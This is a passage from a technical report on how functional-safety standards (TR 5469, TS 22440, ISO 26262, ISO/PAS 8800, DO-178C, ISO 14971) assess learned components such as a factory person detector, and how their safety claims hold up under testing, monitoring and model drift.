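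Separately written versions of an ordinary program can also fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Combining cameras with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) is better than using three similar cameras, because radar and lidar work in the dark. But a steel rack can hide a crouching worker from both a camera and a lidar, so the firm has to measure how often the detectors miss the same person. For very strict targets, that again requires an impossible amount of testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures were about a thousand times more frequent than they would have been if the failures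 were independent, yet a hundred years of testing would probably have shown none. For a target of 5 in 10,000, the firm doesn't need to measure shared misses separately, because it can test all three detectors together on 6,000 entries.

### Uncertainty estimates and outside monitors

Another approach is to have the detector give a confidence level with each answer, so that the arm can stop when confidence is low. This is useful only if the confidence levels are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. The committee says that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data resemble what the system will encounter in use.

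Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee. In a simple version for the factory, the firm stages 1,999 entries, records the detector's score for each and sets the stopping threshold at the lowest score. If the next entry comes from the same mix of people and conditions, each of the 2,000 entries is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the new one falls below the threshold is therefore at most 1 in 2,000, or 5 in 10,000. This bound does not depend on how the network works. It holds even for a bad detector, although the threshold might then be so low that the arm hardly ever moves.

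The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of 1,999 entries, so a factory owner who wants 95 percent confidence in this particular threshold needs about 6,000 entries, as before. It is also an average over people, so the detector could miss every crouching worker if crouching were rare enough. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix changes, for example in winter. For more complicated outputs, such as the likely paths of several people, the committee found in 2025 that engineers still calibrated case by case. One tool in the 2025 verification competition used conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

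Monitors outside the model can check whether the conditions in the safety claim hold. A light meter can stop the arm when the hall lights fail, and a tilt sensor can stop it when a forklift knocks the camera. These are ordinary parts with known failure rates, so engineers can assess them under IEC 61508 in the usual way, but they catch only the problems that somebody thought of.

A novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is meant to catch the rest, but it is usually a learned component too. The committee explains that networks tend to represent only the features their training required. If everyone in the training pictures was on foot, a person on a mobility scooter may not register as unusual. Engineers can hold back some known kinds of unusual input and measure how many the detector flags, but the result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the ones tested,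 which nobody can check before the system is in use.

A monitor also has to work on the entries that the detector misses. If the detector misses 3 percent of entries, the monitor must stop the arm in more than 98 percent of those cases to bring the combined miss rate down to 5 in 10,000. A hard entry may well cause both to fail, so the firm would have to test them together.

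## What do the ISO and IEC documents on AI in safety functions ask for?

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It offers a way to classify uses of AI, a long list of things to consider and some safer designs. Engineers are already using an idea from the report when they mount a light meter beside a learned detector so that a robot arm stops when the hall goes dark. According to the report, mature safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A joint ISO and IEC group is writing requirements on the same subjects in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

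### Sorting the uses of AI

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. In the first, AI performs a safety function itself, as when the detector stops the arm. In the second, AI runs the machine and ordinary safety functions guard it, as when a learned program plans the arm's movements and a switch on the gate cuts the power. In the third, AI helps developers build a safety function. TR 5469 does not cover AI that helps to design an inherently safer machine or to write warnings for its users.

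A classification scheme then places each use at one of six levels. (The factory examples are invented.)

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can act automatically | The detector stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot act automatically | A model watches a relay for wear and alerts a technician |
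| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can act automatically | A model writes code for the stopping function |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot act automatically | A model writes code for a warning lamp |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner causes more jams, so people enter more often |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A model on another computer counts finished parts |

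The scheme also assigns a class according to how far existing methods can assure the technology. Developers can build and review a Class I element entirely under existing safety standards. Class II also needs additional methods, which are available, while for Class III nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. At level D, existing safety standards suffice for every class. At every other level, Class II needs additional requirements and Class III has no known way to gain acceptance. Those other levels also assume that all learning happens before the system goes into use, so a detector that kept learning from the factory's own pictures would not fit the scheme at A1.

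The factory's detector is at level A1, but its parts can belong to different classes. The software libraries that do its arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. An annex marks most of the software techniques in IEC 61508 as usable for AI elements. Coding standards work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the network.

Another annex works through a case similar to the factory's, in which a driverless platform carries materials through a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away things are. Ordinary software checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The annex puts the network at level A1 and in Class II.

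The network has less to get right in this design than in the factory's detector. Nobody has to define a person, because a pallet and a crouching worker both count as obstacles, and a tester can check an estimated distance with a tape measure. The drawback is that the platform also stops for pallets.

The reasoning behind "Class II" is thin. The annex names several properties the network should have, analyses one of them at one stage, and states that the same analysis finds suitable methods for the rest. The class therefore records that methods exist, but not how many people the network misses after the firm has used them. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether the methods are enough, and whether the detector has any route to acceptance depends on that judgement.

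### From data to acceptance criteria

For elements that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise (including training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them into topics, finds methods for each topic and derives acceptance criteria. An overall argument, such as a safety case, must then show that these criteria agree with a general principle of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

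In the warehouse example, the properties for data acquisition are specifiability and robustness. The developer has to say which images the network needs and how well the system copes when, for instance, a camera ages. At the training stage, the developer still considers specifiability but not robustness, and also considers whether the warehouse will differ from the training data, whether anyone can verify the network's performance, and whether people can understand how it works.

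A parallel example about cars shows what criteria for training data might look like. The developer specifies the amount of data, the weather, the road types and the treatment of partly hidden objects. Two independent annotators mark every image, and a third re-marks a random 10 percent.

At the output stage, the warehouse developer defines a correct answer and the range of inputs to test, then measures performance per pixel, per image, per sequence of images and over the whole data set. Performance per sequence matters most for the factory because one timely detection is enough. Independent reviewers check the test results, and the developer decides in advance when testing will stop. The example gives no numbers for these criteria.

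TR 5469 is more specific about what a test set should contain. The set needs enough data for every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, covering the reasonable variations of each. Results should also stay stable across inputs that a person would treat as the same. In the factory, that means including workers who enter to clear a jam, some of them crouching or in hooded coats, and checking that a slight tilt of the camera doesn't change the answer.

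Testing every combination of variations is usually impossible, so an annex suggests covering every pair of values instead. With ten kinds of variation and five values each, a few dozen well-chosen scenes can do this. This is a good way to find blind spots, but it doesn't replace the 6,000 entries needed to meet the seldom-entered cell's target.

### Three ways to guard a learned component

TR 5469 favors a design that tolerates failures over one that only tries to improve the AI. One design pattern adds a simpler backup that uses no AI. A monitor watches the learned component's inputs, outputs or internal state and hands control to the backup when it detects something abnormal. The backup may simply cut the power. The monitor can also be a learned component, but then the developer has to justify its independence.

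In the supervisor pattern, ordinary software sets safe limits, and the learned component is free to act within them. If AI planned the arm's movements, a supervisor could cap its speed whenever the gate was open. The limits have to allow for momentum, because an arm about to leave the safe zone can't stop at once. They also shouldn't be too tight. TR 5469 warns that a learned component under simple limits may end up behaving just like the limiter, which would remove the reason for using a learned component.

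The last pattern runs several models and combines their outputs, for example by voting. Three independent detectors that each miss 3 percent of entries would easily meet the limit for the seldom-entered cell if any one of them could stop the arm. If two of the three had to agree, they would miss about 2.6 in 1,000 entries, five times the limit. Majority voting avoids many false stops, but here it would exceed the limit even if the detectors were fully independent.

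The backup pattern suits the seldom-entered cell better. Suppose the factory adds a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance that cuts the arm's power when something breaks them. If the curtain fails on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands, the safety claim can rest on it alone. The detector can stay, perhaps to slow the arm as someone approaches, but it drops to level C, and nobody has to prove its miss rate. TR 5469 suggests separating AI from the risk in this way when developers can't easily tell whether the AI's answers are right. The curtain also stops the arm for every carton and forklift that passes through, which may be why the owner wanted a detector.

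If a cheaper curtain failed on 5 in 1,000 demands, the detector would have to catch at least nine in ten of the people the curtain missed. If the two devices fail independently, 29 representative entries in a row without a miss would show this with 95 percent confidence, compared with 6,000 for the detector alone. A detector that misses 3 percent of entries would be more than good enough here, though far from adequate by itself.

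Independent failures are also more plausible for this pair than for three cameras, because whether the beam fails has nothing to do with whether a worker is crouching. But if both devices cut the power through the same relay, neither can cut it when the relay's contact welds shut.

### Kinds of diversity

TR 5469 advises combining redundancy with diversity, so that the same mistake is less likely to appear in every copy. It names eight kinds of diversity, which the factory could apply as follows.

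| Kind of diversity | What it could mean for the detectors |
|---|---|
| Teams | Two firms build them separately |
| Labelling rules | One set of labels marks whole bodies, the other only visible parts |
| Problem formulation | One detector looks for people, the other for anything that isn't empty floor |
| Training data | The pictures come from different factories |
| Hardware | They run on different makes of processor |
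| Sensing | One uses a camera, the other radar |
| Self-checks | One tests itself with a known picture, the other compares successive frames |
| AI technology | One is a neural network, the other a different kind of model |

The list is useful, but it gives no way to convert diversity into a lower miss rate. TR 5469 notes that many diversity metrics exist but leaves open whether they are suitable for choosing the members of a group. Elsewhere, it more optimistically describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. The joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment are a reason to doubt that this works. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. A simulator can reveal only the shared failures that it reproduces, so if its simulated workers never crouch behind a steel rack,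 the result is no evidence that the networks will detect workers who do.

### What a doubter can check

Nobody can certify a product to TR 5469, because it describes what developers do or consider and sets no requirements that a product could fail. But it helps the factory's owner ask better questions, with answers that don't depend on the firm's opinion of its product. She can ask for the detector's usage level and confirm it by checking whether the detector's signal stops the arm. She can look through the test data for each dangerous scenario, have someone relabel a sample of the pictures, and inspect records showing that the testers had no part in the training.

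The thresholds do depend on the developer, who selects the properties case by case, chooses the metrics, sets the standard for data coverage and decides when testing is complete. If a firm can't collect enough data for some case, one of the known measures in the annex on data is to loosen the coverage standard and record what the firm checked individually instead. The owner could see from the record that the firm had loosened the standard, but TR 5469 would give her no minimum to hold it to. Simulation raises a similar difficulty. TR 5469 gives detailed advice on judging a simulator, including comparing its results with real tests, but notes that simulators are not typically standardised and that developers explain them to reviewers during certification.

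An owner can use IEC 61508 to find one important threshold, because TR 5469 holds that the level of safety a system needs doesn't depend on whether it uses AI. TR 5469 also describes setting the size of a test from the target failure rate and the chosen confidence level. If she knows the cell's failure-rate limit and chooses a confidence level, she can work out how many entries the firm needs. TR 5469 mentions 95 percent confidence, but only as an example.

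She also needs to know the mix of entries in the test. According to TR 5469, it is appropriate to include rare but dangerous events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This makes the test more demanding, but the raw miss rate then no longer estimates the miss rate in use.

### The successor, TS 22440

TS 22440 could give the owner something to hold a firm to, because the first of its three parts sets requirements. The other two give guidance and examples of application. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the page on part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements concern terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for the same three cases as TR 5469. The list does not include performance thresholds. Firms are to use the document with the applicable functional safety standards, which would still have to supply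 the target. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also considers how security threats can affect safety and gives specific details on machine learning.

The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2025. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) described the group's direction as bringing the habits of functional safety management to AI developers: managing requirements, controlling versions and giving solid proof that the concept is valid. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, noted that some people would not want strict rules for risk reductions below SIL 1. He thought the questions were still worth asking, because people readily put data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. The detector behind the cheaper light curtain, which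 has to catch nine people in ten, is at the lower boundary of SIL 1.

The joint group is closely linked to IEC 61508. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) names Audrey Canning and Riccardo Mariani as its leaders. Canning also leads the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, and Mariani co-leads the team for its first two parts. The standard's draft third edition relies on the joint group's work for Class II software.

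Those requirements may arrive late. The comment period on the draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project's catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. At the end of May, Belliardi listed all three parts as still in progress. TR 5469 appeared about half a year after the summer 2023 date given in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). The final text of TS 22440 also still needs a vote, so publication before the end of 2026 looks unlikely. If it comes out after the third edition of IEC 61508, expected early in 2027, the new edition will refer makers of Class II components to requirements they can't yet obtain.

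## How do road, air and medical standards judge a learned component?

TS 22440 is still a draft, but makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices already have learned components that need approval, so their standards bodies and regulators have started work without it. This section compares the sectors by what the maker must claim, what evidence counts, who checks it, and when.

### Cars that break

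ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, deals with harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The carmaker starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers rate each way a function could go wrong by how badly it could injure someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that could happen (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the injury (1 to 3). The standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

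Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, reproduce the conversion table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). The table amounts to adding up the ratings. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and the maximum of 10 gives D, the strictest grade. A total below 7 is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety measures. The paper gives an airbag that goes off by itself as an example of ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights as an example of ASIL A.

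The grade tells engineers how much a mistake matters, but it doesn't help them define what counts as a mistake for a learned component. Pavlitska and colleagues applied the hazard analysis to the neural vision system of a car that drives itself some or all of the time. One resulting safety goal was that the system should reliably detect objects in varied, previously unseen situations. Nobody can test that goal as it stands, because the set of unseen situations has no boundary within which to draw a sample.

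### Cars that work as designed

ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. One example is a camera that loses a pedestrian in low sun. The factory's detector has the same kind of problem when it misses a crouching worker even though no part has failed.

Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a hands-off driving feature, in which the car steers itself while the driver keeps watch. The feature is meant only for motorways, and a learned component helps decide whether the car is on one. That component could mistake a nearby main road for the motorway, and the car would then offer to take over the steering. Under ISO 26262, they rated this event 2 on each scale. The total of 6 gives QM, which means the component needs no special care under that standard, and they considered the driver responsible for checking the road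 anyway. But ISO 21448 requires a full analysis of the remaining risk, however rare the situation is, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it.

A carmaker can choose among several principles to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces, requiring its benefits to outweigh the risks it adds, or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The choice can affect whether a system is judged acceptable. For example, the average safety record of human drivers includes drunk and sleepy ones, so a system could beat that average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

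The carmaker then divides the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario and tests each one. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. To be 95 percent confident of meeting it, the carmaker needs about 3 million representative kilometres without an event, which 100 test cars could cover by driving 30,000 kilometres each. That is expensive but possible, whereas a limit of one failure in a billion hours would require hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

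Their example requirements for the road-recognising component are precise, but meeting them would not ensure that the car meets that limit. The component must be right at least 99 percent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, an error rate of 1 percent at five scores a second means 1,800 errors in ten hours, whereas the second requirement allows only one. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times the rate in the overall limit. The car would meet the overall limit only if no more than one in a thousand false classifications led to an undesired event.

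The paper presents these figures only as a proof of concept. A firm is meant to compare its test results with the limit. If the risk is too high, the firm tightens the requirements, for example by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. It then needs new test drives, because a threshold chosen to suit the old ones will look better than it is.

### Requirements for AI in cars

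ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds AI-specific requirements to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, so under ISO and IEC rules it must become a standard or lapse within six years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary code, including code that prepares the model's input.

The carmaker begins a safety argument and writes safety requirements for the AI system, based on the hazard analysis, the definition of the possible inputs and any weaknesses that have shown up in use. Each safety requirement must be traceable to a data requirement and back. If the car has to recognise cyclists in rain, the data must include them, and a reviewer who finds those pictures can trace why they are there. If the model can't meet a requirement, the carmaker can change other parts of the design, perhaps by restricting the feature to dry weather or adding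 another kind of sensor. Monitoring continues after sale, and a modified system needs approval again.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, concluded that the car industry's AI safety standards lagged behind general AI standards on data and the life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both. They also note that developers often train a ready-made vision model further for a particular task, which changes its parameters and makes earlier tests or proofs obsolete. Component makers can sell the same pre-assessed sensor to several industries under IEC 61508, but a supplier can't validate a general vision model once and sell it as a proven part for each customer to retrain.

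### A battery gauge under two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies the division between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. Nobody can measure the charge directly, and its relationship to voltage, current and temperature is complicated, so some designs use a neural network. If the network's estimate is too low, charging can continue past the safe point. In the worst case, the battery overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment.

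The researchers, at the Swedish institute RISE, put the network inside a "safety cage". A simple monitor without AI watches the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. This resembles the supervisor and backup patterns in TR 5469. An assessor can check the monitor under ISO 26262 in the usual way and needs ISO/PAS 8800 only for the network. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure of the network, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. The researchers found several failures that the network's own assessment would have to cover, including an estimate that gets stuck at a plausible value.

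They then tested how the network reacts to corrupted inputs. A computer stores each reading of voltage, current or temperature as 64 binary digits. In each run they forced one digit to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge of the battery, then compared the network's estimates with its estimates from clean readings. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Digits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data the most but changed the estimates least, so an engineer couldn't have judged which faults were most dangerous from the inputs alone. Some faults had an effect only at certain charge levels. One voltage fault made a marked difference only when the battery was below about 44 percent, so a test on a full battery would have missed it.

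These results support the case for a monitor, but they are a small part of the evidence an assessor would need. A stuck digit is a classic hardware fault that ISO 26262 already covers. The experiment did not test for poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, the weakness peculiar to learned components. The network came from other researchers, worked well at room temperature, and was trained on six discharge cycles, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The team compared the network's estimates with its earlier ones, not with the battery's true charge, and left the monitor for later work.

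### The safety case, and who checks a car

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard names problems specific to neural networks, such as inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Of the nine documents they compared, they credit only UL 4600 with at least touching on all five of the weaknesses they examined. A safety case suits new technology because the maker can choose its own methods. But the checker must then judge an argument instead of going through a checklist, so the result depends more on the checker's skill.

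The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, usually becomes involved near the end of development, according to the National Academies committee. Some other countries require type approval, in which an authority tests a car model before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157, for example, sets scenarios that a car with automated lane keeping must pass. The committee compares this to a driving test, but warns that physical tests can't cover the variety of real roads, so simulation must supplement them. It also wants experts to keep changing the scenarios so that makers can't design a system to pass particular ones.

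### Why tracing fails in the cockpit

Aviation software must be documented more strictly. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. For example, they would link a requirement to warn the pilot when the plane is low and the wheels are up to particular lines of code and to tests of those lines. A reviewer can also work backwards from the code, and any line that serves no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody intended.

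DO-178C, the aviation software standard, depends on this chain, and a trained model breaks it in the middle. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility as one reason for aviation to adopt machine learning. If a system must find the runway in fog, engineers can trace that requirement to foggy training pictures and to a test on other foggy pictures. But they can't identify a part of the network that handles fog, or tell which of its weights serve no requirement.

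Code coverage also stops being a useful check on the tests. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that no test reached may hide a fault. In many neural networks, a single picture runs nearly all the code, so coverage reaches its maximum almost immediately and gives little evidence of how the network will treat the next picture.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with evidence about data and training. In its account for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably in a declared operational domain, along with robustness tests, version control, and checks on how the developer collected, selected and labelled the data. The evidence must cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions and connect to the aircraft's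 safety assessment. The effort required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone else fully verifies its output.

This resembles the link between requirements and data in ISO/PAS 8800, and it has the same limit. It can show that the developer gathered foggy pictures, but only testing on separate pictures can show that the network learned to cope with fog. Aviation would therefore rely more on test statistics for learned components than it does for ordinary software, where DO-178C doesn't accept statistical failure rates at all. Aviation also has some of the strictest targets, which are the hardest to demonstrate by testing.

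### Aviation's unfinished documents

EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE, an American engineering society, are jointly writing the aviation industry's standard for learned components. Their committee dates from 2019, and the standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee first published a statement of concerns and a list of terms, then released a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, with a mid-September deadline (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target publication date is June 2026 in slides from SAE and EUROCAE (2025), but the end of December on EUROCAE's page about the working group. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development.

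ED-324's title in the consultation describes it as a "process standard". So, like DO-178C, it is mainly about how developers work, and Fenton and Neil's old objection applies: someone has to show that following the process makes the product safer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

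EASA's own documents are further along but not yet binding. Its March 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their oversight. A proposed new issue, from June 2026, adds systems that run with little or no human intervention. It also adds other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA gave the public ten weeks to comment. The agency also commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis to find practical ways of meeting its expectations. The study examined how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust the models are.

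In November 2025 EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in every sector. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency is now moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

Aviation authorities get involved earlier than road regulators. The National Academies committee notes that the American regulator, the FAA, generally has to be involved early in the development of a safety system. EASA recommends informal technical discussions before anyone settles the route to approval, partly to avoid late surprises. Early involvement lets a regulator object to a data plan before the developer has spent years on it, rather than only accept or reject the result at the end.

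### Medicine weighs harm against benefit

Suppose a firm sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires the firm to identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm from each would be, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after sale. The standard leaves the firm to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the firm may argue that the device's medical benefits outweigh a risk it can't reduce further.

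Missed tumours and false alarms can both hurt a patient, whereas a false alarm in a factory mainly interrupts production. If 50 of 10,000 people scanned have a tumour, software that misses 4 percent of tumours and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people would miss two patients and call back about 500 healthy people, some of whom may have an unnecessary biopsy. With a lower threshold, the software would find more tumours but raise more false alarms. A miss rate alone is therefore not a sufficient safety claim for a diagnostic device.

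IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software. A failure of class A software could not cause injury, a failure of class B software could cause minor injury, and a failure of class C software could cause serious injury or death. The higher classes require more documented design and testing. DO-178C also grades software by severity, and the firm faces the same difficulty in describing the design of a trained network. The National Academies committee lists both medical standards among those that often underpin national rules.

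BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide from 2023, applies the steps of ISO 14971 to machine learning and describes typical hazards, such as biased data and users who trust the output too much. It gives a firm a better list of hazards to check for, but sets no numerical threshold for the tumour software to meet.

Clinical evidence sets medicine apart. A firm can check its software's results on patients' scans against diagnoses that doctors later confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, rather than against someone's labels for the images. It can also compare patients whose doctors used the software with patients whose doctors didn't. This measures the software's effect on health, including the effects of doctors ignoring correct warnings or following wrong ones.

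Such tests are feasible because the errors are fairly common and ordinary care isn't perfect. If the software finds all of 300 confirmed tumours, the firm can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar ones. If one person in 200 has a tumour, the firm would need scans from about 60,000 people to find 300, a large but achievable number. An aircraft builder would learn almost nothing from a trial of the same design about a component that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

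Some devices lack this evidence. Many enter the American market after the firm shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new trial. Even a good trial tests a device only on the patients and equipment it included, so its result may not hold at another hospital.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices in the United States. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Much of the machine learning in medical imaging only advises a clinician, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this approach inconsistent with much safety engineering, where engineers are expected to show before use that a system is safe without human intervention.

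### Common steps and different bargains

In all three sectors, the maker must state the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Carmakers call this the operational design domain, EASA calls it a declared operational domain, and medical firms describe the intended use and patients. All three sectors also start from an analysis of what could go wrong, and their newer documents add requirements for data. A record of where pictures came from, who labelled them and which conditions they cover would help a checker in any of the three sectors.

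The three sectors justify risk to the public in different ways. A carmaker may be able to argue that its system prevents more accidents than it causes. A medical firm can weigh a risk against a benefit to the same patient, who can often refuse the device. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours makes no allowance for such benefits, and EASA says that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations. Because the sectors compare risk with different things, tightening a numerical limit would not make one sector's safety claim equivalent to another's.

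The three sectors also rely on different kinds of evidence. Driving tests show how often a car gets into dangerous situations, tracing shows that a program meets its specification, and a clinical trial shows what happens to patients. A vision model that passed a clinical trial would come with records useful to a carmaker, but no evidence of how it performs around pedestrians. A single standard for all three sectors would have to allow for these differences.

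| Question | Road | Air | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the maker claim? | No unreasonable risk from faults, or from the limits of a function that works as designed, in stated driving conditions | The system performs its intended function safely in a declared operational domain | The remaining risk is acceptable for the stated use and patients, given the benefit |
| What evidence counts? | Hazard analysis, tests by scenario, data linked to requirements, a safety argument | Tracing from requirements to code and tests; for trained models, draft rules on data, training and robustness | Risk analysis, software records, measured performance on patients and sometimes a clinical trial |
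| Who checks it? | The maker, any assessor it hires, and a regulator or type-approval authority | The aviation authority, such as the FAA or EASA | The FDA in the United States; in the EU, a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices |
| When? | Often near the end of development in the United States; before sale where type approval applies | From early in development | Before sale, with information from use afterwards |

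## How do standards keep a claim true after the system changes?

In cars, aircraft and medicine, most checking happens before a system goes into use. The result applies to one version under the test conditions, and it can stop being true in two ways. The firm can change the system, for instance by retraining the model, patching the code around it or switching to another supplier's model. The system's surroundings can also change, as when the factory with the robot arm adds a night shift.

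### How unchanged models degrade

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how models' performance changes as they age. The researchers paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on hospital delays, weather, flights and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it a random number of days later and divided its error by its error at the time of training. Performance degraded with age in 91 percent of the 128 pairs, although the researchers had avoided datasets with abrupt changes. One neural network stayed accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model remained accurate on the same data, so monitoring the data alone would not have warned the network's owner.

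*High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for pathology departments, points out that the 91 percent is not a failure rate for products. A model that predicts tomorrow's share price can also go out of date for more reasons than one that recognises people.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed clinical prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as they should be, and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. Each cell gives the value before deployment, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

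| System | Ranking score | Calibration slope | Delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

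The first two systems still ranked patients almost as well in the first six months, but their risk figures were already wrong. By the later period, patients given a 50 percent risk by the deterioration system had a true risk of about 41 percent. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed late. Missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory values that had not yet arrived, tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in the patients did. But four systems in one organisation are a small sample. Doctors who act on a warning can also prevent the event it predicted, which makes a good model appear to overestimate risk.

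The choice of model also affects how long a claim stays true. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of network on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and tested them on data from later periods. The networks that were most accurate on their own period tended to degrade fastest. Networks that reused general features learned elsewhere were less accurate at first but declined more gradually. A certifier who prefers the model with the best test score may therefore approve the one that degrades fastest.

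Regular retraining can help. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), the gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month kept widening. But according to *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), current metrics can't distinguish a model that has failed to adapt from data that have become harder. If hooded winter coats make people harder for any camera to recognise, the factory may need another sensor instead of a retrained network.

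### The older rule

IEC 61508 and the medical software standard IEC 62304 require a firm to analyze which functions and hazards a change could affect before making it. The firm then returns to the earliest affected stage of development and repeats the verification from there. If a programmer changes how long the arm waits before restarting, a reviewer can find every part of the program that uses the delay and retest it. The National Academies committee notes that most sector standards and regulations require retesting and recertification after changes, and expects learned components to need additional rules.

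An impact analysis is meant to limit the work a firm must repeat after a change, but retraining defeats that purpose. One round can alter every parameter in the network, and retraining only the last layer may still change the answer to any picture. The firm must therefore assume that the change could affect everything and repeat the whole test.

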